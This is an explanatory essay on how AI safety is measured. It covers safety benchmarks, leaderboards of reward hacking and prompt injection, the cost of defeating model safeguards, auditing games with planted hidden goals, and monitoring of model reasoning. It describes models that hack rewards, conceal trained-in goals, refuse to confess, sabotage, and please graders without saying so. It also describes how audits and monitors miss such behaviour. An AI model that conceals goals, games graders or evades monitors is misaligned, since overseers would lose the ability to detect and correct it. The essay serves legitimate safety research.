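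The results for scalable oversight, which is research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, can also be read another way. Researchers in this area use hard question sets such as GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, because they need questions that a human supervisor can't easily answer. It is therefore unsurprising that GPQA scores track capability (the correlation was 0.78). The research aims to find out whether a supervisor can get the right answer from a stronger system, and a model's own score does not show that. Ren and colleagues reply that existing evaluations fail to separate the two, which is a fair criticism of the evaluations but not of the research problem.

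*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, also gave advice. If a problem shrinks as models become more capable, safety researchers should leave it to capability researchers and work on the problems that remain. A reader objected that the correlations describe past models, not the benchmarks themselves. Newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also artificially lower a correlation by choosing models that have had particular safety training. A co-author agreed that the correlations do not show cause and might not persist, but defended them as a starting point.

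A footnote in the post gives a more serious caveat. A high correlation might mean that capable models will solve the problem, but it might also mean that the test fails to capture the problem. If TruthfulQA really measures honesty, for example, honesty is improving without much help from safety researchers. If it measures knowledge of common misconceptions, the trend is weak evidence about whether a model will lie when it has a reason to. The advice to move on is safe only in the first case, and a correlation doesn't show which case holds.

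### Do the results hold for newer models?

Later studies, each covering part of this question with newer models, disagree. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to misuse dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, models that act through software tools, on long computer tasks and found that more capable ones were generally safer. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which ranks 18 models, suggested that improving reasoning alone might erode safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calls contradictory conclusions "the expected outcome" because the tests differ so much in what they cover and how they score it.

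The most careful check is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which ran four tests of agents' safety, using each test's official code, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure whether a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the comparison rests mainly on the other three tests.

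The same 18 models ranked very differently on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, scoring 0.89 out of 1, but nearly the worst on InjecAgent, scoring 0.32. On R-Judge it classed only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Its good AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of ability, because a model that attempts a harmful task and fails also gets a safe score.

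The results also show that correlations based on only a few models are unreliable. The correlation between scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. They also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and good behaviour in these tests weakened from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40.

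The earlier study covered only 26 models, so chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in twenty. The correlations of 0.8 and −0.9 are far outside that range, but the ones for stereotypes and human-written jailbreaks are not. Those benchmarks may have no relationship with capability, or a moderate one that the study was too small to detect.

Wang and colleagues also found that R-Judge rewards a program with no judgement at all. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" is right 52.7% of the time and catches everything:

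F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

That beat five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell the two types of record apart to some extent. Whether R-Judge seemed to measure capability also depended on the metric. For the same set of answers, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.16.

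### What 210 benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 170 (81%) test only for risks their designers specified in advance, such as offensive statements about particular groups or known ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already expect. Five cover problems well known elsewhere in machine learning that safety tests usually leave out, such as models failing on unfamiliar data, and only two could reveal something nobody had anticipated.

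On most benchmarks, a high score means that a model avoided the failures someone had thought of. This is useful, but it is weak evidence about a new kind of system. Most of the tests are also much simpler than real use. In 68% of the benchmarks, the model responds to only a single message.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks report a pass rate as their main or only result. A pass rate counts every failure equally, so a rude joke can count as much as instructions for making a poison. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction with something like earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 mostly rely on the designers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. The exact counts depend on how the reviewers classified each benchmark, and Yu and colleagues describe them as indicative.

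A pass rate is the share of a safety test's prompts that a model handled safely, and the test's designers chose how many prompts of each kind to include. Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and a pass rate measures neither.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction, which multiplies the failure rate in a category by how often people really make such requests:

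adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, taking refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The main table in their paper swaps the refusal rates, and the results, for violence and sexual content. An appendix has them the right way round, and these are the figures recalculated per million requests:

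| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Requests the model would not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7,900 | about 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59,300 | about 11,500 |

The model's refusal rates for violent and sexual requests differ by about four percentage points, but it would let through nearly ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones, and about a thousand times as many as self-harm requests.

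Yu and colleagues say that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category but not across several. The appendix gives refusal rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. On average across the four categories, Opus refused 85.1% of harmful requests and Llama 82.9%. But per million real requests, Opus would let through about 20,000 harmful ones and Llama about 13,700, because Opus refused only 68.8% of sexual requests, by far the most common type, while Llama refused 80.2%.

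The adjusted figure still ignores severity, so neither ranking is correct. Most people would rather a chatbot write a thousand erotic stories than help one person plan an attack. The share of each type of request also changes with the product and its users, and the people in WildChat are not a random sample. The adjustment is least useful for the rarest and worst harms, because their share of real requests is tiny and poorly known.

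Another calculation in the review adds the cost of each failure. For copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo on a platform with 1,000 daily users:

yearly cost = failure rate × share of relevant requests × chance of legal action × requests per year × typical award

Multiplying 0.6%, 1%, 0.2%, 3.65 million and $31,591 gives about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each number to a power of ten and get $10,000. They stress that the estimate is only an illustration, partly because they had no figure for how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright and used the total number of attempts instead.

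The estimate also uses the typical award, but an expected cost requires the average, which a few enormous awards pull far above the typical one. If awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread that the review reports, the average is about 13 times the typical award and the expected cost would be nearer $180,000. Hubbard's warning about quantities in which extreme cases matter most applies here.

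The review's last example covers how chatbots respond to American teenagers who discuss their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times as great, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A health regulator would want this estimate, but a parent choosing a chatbot would want the failure rate, which is the same for both. The adjustment mainly changes what a score measures, from how a model behaves to how much harm its use may cause, rather than making it more accurate.

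### The trackers of late 2026

Several organisations now combine safety tests into public rankings of the latest models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported the results for 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 0.8%, and three other OpenAI models came next. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 4.1%, while Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were all above 10%.

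*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports scores ranging from 0.8% to 62.8%. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, scores ranged from 2.3% to 94.3%. Models with downloadable weights did worst overall. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be noise, so the tracker does distinguish models that do well on these tests from models that do badly.

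Small differences at the top are harder to interpret. A failure rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios is less than one failure, so Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times. Repeated runs show how consistently a model behaves in those scenarios, but not how it would behave in others. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use.

Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent meets 100 independent opportunities in a week, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once at a rate of 0.8%, and a 98% chance at 4.1%. Real opportunities may be less tempting than the ones in the test, so these figures are probably too high, but even a small rate adds up over many opportunities.

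These rates can't be compared with the 45% of cases in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks, so they don't show that Anthropic has cut cheating by a factor of ten. The tasks were different, and a model given an impossible task can only cheat or admit failure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on another set of tasks, which gave them opportunities to skip verification steps or tamper with the functions that evaluate the work. Its name is almost identical to that of Gray Swan's test, but there is no reason to expect the two tests to produce the same rates.

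The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, released on 1 December 2026, combines five evaluations of how models respond to harmful requests and to harmless ones on similar subjects (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The harmless requests are necessary because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score. The index measures refusal only for harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response is more debatable. The launch article also mentions incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects, but a model that refuses every harmful request can still behave this way.

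Artificial Analysis combines the two rates in a weighted average that counts refusals more. How much more can decide the ranking. Take two invented models:

| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Score if refusals count for 50% | Score if refusals count for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 70% | 84.0 | 92.4 |
| Model B | 90% | 95% | 92.5 | 91.0 |

Model B comes first unless refusing harmful requests counts for more than about 76% of the score. No experiment can find the right weight, because it depends on how many wrongful refusals of students or security researchers are as bad as one harmful request that gets through. A high weight makes sense for help with chemical weapons and much less sense for questions about medicines. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of national security risks that supplies one part of the index, avoids the problem by publishing the two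 rates separately, although it still ranks models by their rate of harmful responses.

Wang and colleagues' results show the same effect with real models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.89 on AgentHarm and 0.32 on InjecAgent, while GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.42 and 0.94. Averaging the two tests equally puts GPT-4.1 nano ahead, 0.68 to 0.61, but Llama is ahead if AgentHarm counts for more than 57% of the total. *DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models for the most serious risks and found that none was best on every dimension, so almost any overall ranking depends on how the dimensions are weighted. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and several of his *Safetywashing* coauthors work, ranks models by their average score on a set of risk tests, which is easy to explain but is still a choice of weights.

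Scores can also depend on test conditions. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself, without the separate filters that can block harmful requests. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But part of the gap between open and proprietary models may come from those filters, so a better score does not necessarily mean that the model itself is more likely to refuse.

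### What is a point worth?

A model's score on a safety benchmark depends on the mix of requests the designers chose. Suppose a benchmark contains 90 crude requests for harmful material and 10 sophisticated ones. If a model that refused only the crude requests improves and refuses half of the sophisticated ones too, its score rises from 90 to 95. If the designers had included 50 of each, the same improvement would have raised the score from 50 to 75. Some critics call this the Y-axis problem, because the vertical axis of a graph of these scores has no real unit. The scores can show roughly which of two models is better and whether a model has passed some milestone, but they can't show that progress is speeding up or that developers are halfway to a safe model.

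Averaging many benchmarks may not cancel out their distortions, because designers tend to write similar tests. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that engineers' methods for calculating risk require variables with a known type of scale, and AI evaluations rarely establish which type their scores have. As with Stevens's minerals, arithmetic that suits one type of scale can reverse rankings on another.

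Psychologists faced a similar problem with school and intelligence tests, and one of their solutions is the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page applies it to 81 models' responses to 400 harmful requests:

chance of a safe response = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is how strongly the AI model tends to respond safely and z is how hard the request is to handle safely. The statistical model estimates both together, so a safe response to a difficult request counts for more. It also spreads out scores near the top of the scale. For a single request, going from a 98% to a 99.5% chance of a safe response is as large a step as going from 50% to 80%, because each multiplies the odds by about four. This better reflects how hard the last few failures are to remove.

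The method can't fix a test that has become too easy. The lab marks HarmBench as saturated, and one of the 81 models responded in the same way to every request, which puts its θ at infinity. The Rasch model also assumes that the same requests are hard for every model, which is doubtful if developers have trained their models against different attacks. Equal differences in θ multiply the odds of a given response by the same factor, but they may not reflect equal differences in harm.

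A better solution, where possible, is to measure something that already has a unit, such as the number of harmful requests a model lets through per million. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past the safeguards of four leading models and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A method counts as reliable if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

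Finding a reliable method of defeating the model cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no reliable method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. The most secure models are therefore more than a hundred times as expensive to defeat as the least secure. Finding a method for a single domain could cost less, and it cost $24 for Grok's weakest domain.

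Dollars form a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that one model is five times as expensive to defeat as another. People outside the field can also compare $58 or $14,000 with what a criminal could afford, which they can't do with a pass rate of 97%.

The figure for the two strongest models is only a lower bound. FAR.AI stopped without finding a way through, so the true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, and a future rise in the bound might reflect more testing instead of better safeguards. All the figures are for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and little expertise, and FAR.AI says a skilled attacker could do much better. If attackers' tools improve, the cost will fall even for an unchanged model. Each edition would have to test old and new models with the same tools to show whether safeguards are improving.

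FAR.AI also stresses that attackers can choose their target. Someone whom one model refuses can try another, so the models' combined security depends mostly on the weakest one that is capable enough to help. If Anthropic and OpenAI doubled the cost of defeating their models, the average cost across the four would almost double, but an attacker could still get help for $58.

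## Can hidden goals and concealed misbehaviour be measured?

Safety benchmarks score what a model does on test tasks, so they detect only flaws that show up in those tasks. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there, so it would have scored full marks on any test that used the original levels. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use this as an example of a system that produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

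Researchers could expose that agent by moving the coin. A language model is harder to expose, because it may be able to work out what its testers are looking for. If a model has acquired a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well whenever it expects someone to check, more tests of the same kind will produce the same good scores.

Some developers therefore also audit their models. Investigators look for unintended behaviour with whatever tools they have, such as long conversations, searches of the training data and examinations of the model's internal activity. But if they find nothing, either there was nothing to find or they missed it. How reassuring that is depends on the audit's sensitivity, the share of real defects that it detects. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If s is the sensitivity:

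chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit = 0.1 × (1 − s) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9]

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden defect, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it would detect the defect 90% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to 1.1%. With a sensitivity of 50%, the chance only falls to 5.3%. For a real model, nobody knows the sensitivity, because nobody has a complete list of the model's defects.

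An auditing game avoids this problem. One group of researchers, the red team, trains a flaw into a model. Other researchers, the auditors, try to find the flaw without being told what it is. Because the red team knows the answer, it can count how often the auditors succeed.

### A model with a planted goal

Anthropic described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its red team trained Claude Haiku 3.5 to secretly try to please reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which used the same model, explains how. The red team first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged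 from harmless ones, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as disliking answers that tell people to see a doctor. The red team then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The model had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and the auditors had to find the single motive that explained them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. This shows that a skilled team can find a concealed goal, but four teams are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, and the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

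The researchers can't repeat the game with auditors who have already learned the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, and few experts are available to recruit.

### AI agents as auditors

In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start again from the same point as often as researchers like. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes three of these agents.

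The first agent, an investigator, played the game with the hidden goal. It could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs had been independent and the combining agent had always recognised a correct answer, four investigators would have reached 43%, and ten would have reached 75%. The investigators therefore probably tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining agent overlooked some correct answers.

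If these rates also applied to a real hidden goal, a clean report from one investigator would lower the developer's estimate from 10% to only 8.8%, and a clean report from the combined system would lower it to 6.1%.

The second agent wrote tests for a particular behaviour, such as excessive deference to users. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that researchers instructed ten models to behave in a particular way and ran the agent five times on each. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished the model with the behaviour from one without it. This task is easier than the investigator's because the agent knows what to look for.

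The third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model, looking for worrying behaviour, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. But it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. The agents struggled most with behaviours that are subtle or hard to trigger, such as deliberately doing poor research or writing code that passes only the specific tests it will face. A reader on LessWrong asked why the failures seemed to coincide with the most dangerous behaviours. The most likely reason is that these behaviours appear only in particular situations, whereas flattery can appear in any conversation. A model concealing a harmful goal would also show it rarely, so this explanation is not very reassuring.

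Anthropic found that winning the game depended on interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with different sets of tools and got a more complicated result. One of the tools was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as one for chocolate in recipes. Agents in the earlier study could win with an autoencoder trained on the planted documents, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs only on general text, and it did not reliably help under any conditions.

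Their own tool did better. In it, one AI model describes the internal activity of the model under study in ordinary language, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Descriptions that allow better reconstructions earn higher rewards. With this tool, agents could find the hidden motive without seeing the training data, but it did not help them find many more of the odd habits.

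The agents did better when they could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented paper, than when they could search all the training data. With access to all of it, they mostly searched data from the later stages, apparently because they expected the problem to come from there.

The 2025 and 2026 win rates can't be compared directly, because the two studies used different AI models as auditors and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the definition of a win. They decided that the earlier grading had given too little credit to agents that found the motive through the model's internal activity, and added a rule to correct this. The change seems reasonable, but anyone tracking progress over time would have to regrade the old runs under the new rule.

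### A number for researchers to raise

Sam Marks, who worked on both of Anthropic's 2025 studies, thinks these win rates could give alignment research a clear measure of progress, which it lacks. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, points out that people who design AI architectures are trying to reduce perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. They can therefore tell whether a new idea works without asking anyone's opinion. Alignment researchers mostly rely on how their papers are received and on a few senior figures who disagree with one another.

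He proposes that auditing researchers try to build tools that increase the win rate of auditing agents on a standard set of games. For example, several research groups have tried disturbing a model's internal activity to make it reveal what it would normally conceal. Each group tested its method in its own way, so nobody can tell which method is best. If each group gave its method to the same auditing agent, researchers could compare the methods directly by how much they changed the agent's win rate.

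Marks claims only that the win rate has "the right shape" for a progress measure. According to the appendix to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, in August 2025 there was only one good game for open-ended audits, the one with the invented Oxford paper. Researchers outside Anthropic could not use it because nobody had published an open version. It also had an unrealistic weakness, since an auditor who came across any of the planted documents would understand most of the answer at once.

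Anthropic had used this game both to improve its agents and to test them, which Marks calls "a massive no-no". An agent tuned for a test can do well on it and badly on anything else. The risk is greater in auditing because the difficult part is thinking of the right hypothesis, and a designer who knows the answer might steer the agent towards it without meaning to.

The most important caveat is that researchers planted the flaws. Planted flaws are like the tagged fish in Hubbard's lake. If they are easier to find than natural ones, the win rate will overstate the sensitivity of a real audit. Marks suggests also testing agents on released models with known natural flaws, such as the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. This would help, but people have already found those flaws, so they may be easier to find than the ones auditors worry about most.

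### Fifty-six models instead of one

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in early 2026, largely solves the shortage of games. It contains 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Some learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. In a summary of the study, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models that learned from documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger version of it.

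The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model and then made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The agent tried each set of tools 16 times on each model, which makes 896 runs per set, compared with four human teams in the original game. These are some of the results:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
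|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion (the model continues a piece of raw text) | 58.0% |
| Automated user messages (the model writes what a user might say) | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the model's answer) | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing tool | 30.9% |
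| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools had a second AI model write many varied prompts for the agent. Without the second model, the same techniques did not help on average, partly because the agent rarely used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Some tools made the agent worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" to describe how a tool can produce good evidence that an agent then fails to use. This gap is a reason to measure whether a tool helps an auditor find the answer, as Marks proposed, instead of whether its output looks informative.

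The success rates are probably somewhat inflated, because wrong guesses carry no penalty. An agent that always included flattery, deference to users and self-promotion among its ten guesses would be correct for 12 of the 56 models (21%) without investigating anything. Differences between tools are more informative than the rates themselves.

The results also depended heavily on how the red team had trained the models. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. For the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer doesn't know which type, if any, a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

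Marks's caveat about planted flaws still applies to AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training leaves traces that may make a model easier to audit than one whose flaws developed more diffusely. Newer tools can exploit these traces. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's predictions with those of a reference model and lists the words that have become more likely. For a model with the 52 invented preferences, the list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of them. The result is impressive, but it shows only that the tool can detect what a red team has recently added. A flaw that grew gradually over months of ordinary training might not leave such clear traces.

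Developers have begun to cite auditing games as evidence about real models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the study shows only that auditing can catch overt saboteurs. Even for those, catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. An article from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that the auditing games in a risk report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model were "not clearly representative".

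### Are bad metrics worse than none?

Marks's proposal started an argument in the comments about whether a field like this should measure its progress with a number at all. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron, because he believes the best science produces new ways of thinking that can't be compared numerically with the old ones. He also thinks alignment is a problem largely because machine learning pursues higher scores instead of explanations. He argues that bigger advances are harder to specify beforehand. For example, nobody could have said in advance which open problems in biology the theory of evolution would solve. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, instead of optimising a proxy that someone else designed. Such a proxy will probably be bad, and he thinks bad metrics are worse than none because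 they lead people astray.

Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none. He said he was not asking people to invent metrics in general, and that Ngo should explain what was wrong with this one. He also argued that a good way to check an insight is to use it to solve a problem nobody else can solve. By 1945, for example, atomic physicists had shown their theories were sound by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

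That example supports only part of his case. Explosive power per gram confirmed nuclear physics, but physicists did not discover the nucleus by trying to increase it. Marks accepts that researchers may not know which problem an insight solves until they have it. Ngo's examples don't entirely support him either. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions by about 43 arcseconds a century, and Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the difference. The number didn't supply the theory, but it let Einstein and everyone else check it. A win rate could be used to check a theory of how models conceal their goals, even if trying to raise it would never produce one.

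AuditBench provides some evidence for Ngo's fear. With automated text completion, the agent found 86.6% of the hidden behaviours in the easiest type of model, but the tool's advantage largely disappeared in the hardest type. A researcher who tested only the easiest models would have thought auditing was nearly solved. A single average can mislead too, but people know about this weakness only because Sheshadri and colleagues measured the same tools on four types of model.

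One commenter defended the proposal on different grounds. Scientists normally don't need an agreed metric, because they can check each other's predictions against reality. In alignment, checking is the difficult part, so researchers depend more on the opinions of a few experts, and a shared test would reduce that dependence. This seems a better argument than the one about physics, as long as the test is hard to pass for the wrong reasons.

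Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, thought that most of the value was in building good test models. He expected each tool to succeed almost always or almost never on a given model, so an increase from 50% to 60% would mean little. AuditBench partly confirms this. On one model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with automated text completion. The 58% average for text completion therefore combines behaviours it reliably exposes with others it rarely exposes. A list of the behaviours each tool can and can't find would be more useful to a developer than the average. Marks replied that agents were still necessary, because without them nobody could repeat a game, and that he took gradual improvements more seriously than Roger did.

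Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research liked the proposal but worried that the test models would not resemble the dangerous ones. Today's models are poor at keeping secrets, so clever questioning works well, but he doesn't expect it to work on the systems that concern him most. The AuditBench results fit this worry, because the best tools all worked by questioning the model. The win rate could keep rising for years while researchers improve a technique that won't work on the most dangerous models.

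Another obstacle is that good test models take a lot of effort to make. Marks estimated that the model with the hidden goal took 8 to 12 months of one person's work, although he thought he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months.

### Does a model follow its grader?

Auditing games measure how well the auditor performs, whereas Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure a hidden property of the model itself, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader will reward, even if its developers or users want something else. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, the model behaves like a well-aligned one, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

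The researchers separate them by changing what the model believes. They make two copies of a model and train each on invented documents. One set implies that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set implies the reverse. Both copies then face the same situation, in which they can finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

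reward-seeking = rate of broken promises if the grader rewards finishing − rate if the grader rewards honesty

A model that ignores its grader's preferences should score around zero. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would work less well, because a capable model might not believe it or might think it is a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in a capability training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, so the difference rose from 16 percentage points to 78. The odds of a broken promise were about 2 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the early version, and 68 times as high for the late one.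 The difference therefore increased on both scales, though the size of the increase depends on the scale.

The researchers also used documents about harmless preferences, such as which of two styles of code the grader liked. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly favoured the grader over users or developers. Their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests the training made the model more sensitive to graders rather than to whatever it had read.

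They checked the method on models whose objectives they already knew, as in an auditing game. They also tested it on a version of OpenAI's publicly downloadable model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader changed the cheating model's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

This is one of the most convincing measures of a hidden property so far, because it compares a model with itself and its result has a clear unit. But it is narrow. The o3 results describe unfinished versions without safety training, not the model OpenAI released. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version keep its promises more often. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases its grader to protect some other goal, and a model with a hidden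 goal unrelated to graders could score zero.

A LessWrong reader wondered whether the method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* works partly because nobody has yet used it in training. If developers rewarded low scores, models might learn to distrust documents like those the method uses, and their scores could fall without the models becoming any less reward-seeking. That would be another case of Goodhart's law, so developers would do better to keep the test out of training.

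### Could an overseer catch it?

Even if developers can't be sure that a model has no hidden goal, they can ask whether they would notice the model acting on one. Monitorability is how well an overseer, often another AI model, can detect misbehaviour from the model's actions or from its visible reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer.

A useful score has to count false alarms as well as misses, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch all misbehaviour. One simple score multiplies the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches (its sensitivity) by the share of harmless actions it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and one that flags everything scores zero. False alarms matter more when misbehaviour is rare. If one action in a thousand is harmful, only about 1.6% of the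 first monitor's alarms will be real, and someone will have to check the false ones too.

To calculate such a score, researchers need cases where they know what the monitor should find, as in an auditing game. They can create these by telling a model to misbehave, but this measures what the model can do when instructed, not how often it would misbehave without being told to.

The monitorability score also depends on the monitor, so a developer could improve the score by using a better monitor without changing the model. A comparison over time therefore has to test old and new models with the same monitor. Monitorability could then be a good leading indicator, because it could fall before any incident occurred.

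A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can find motives that the finished work would not show. Højmark and colleagues cite early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it.

But reading a model's reasoning misses some reward-seeking. On the researchers' own tests for it, the two o3 versions mentioned their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model did what it thought the grader wanted without mentioning the grader.

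## When does a good result stop being evidence of safety?

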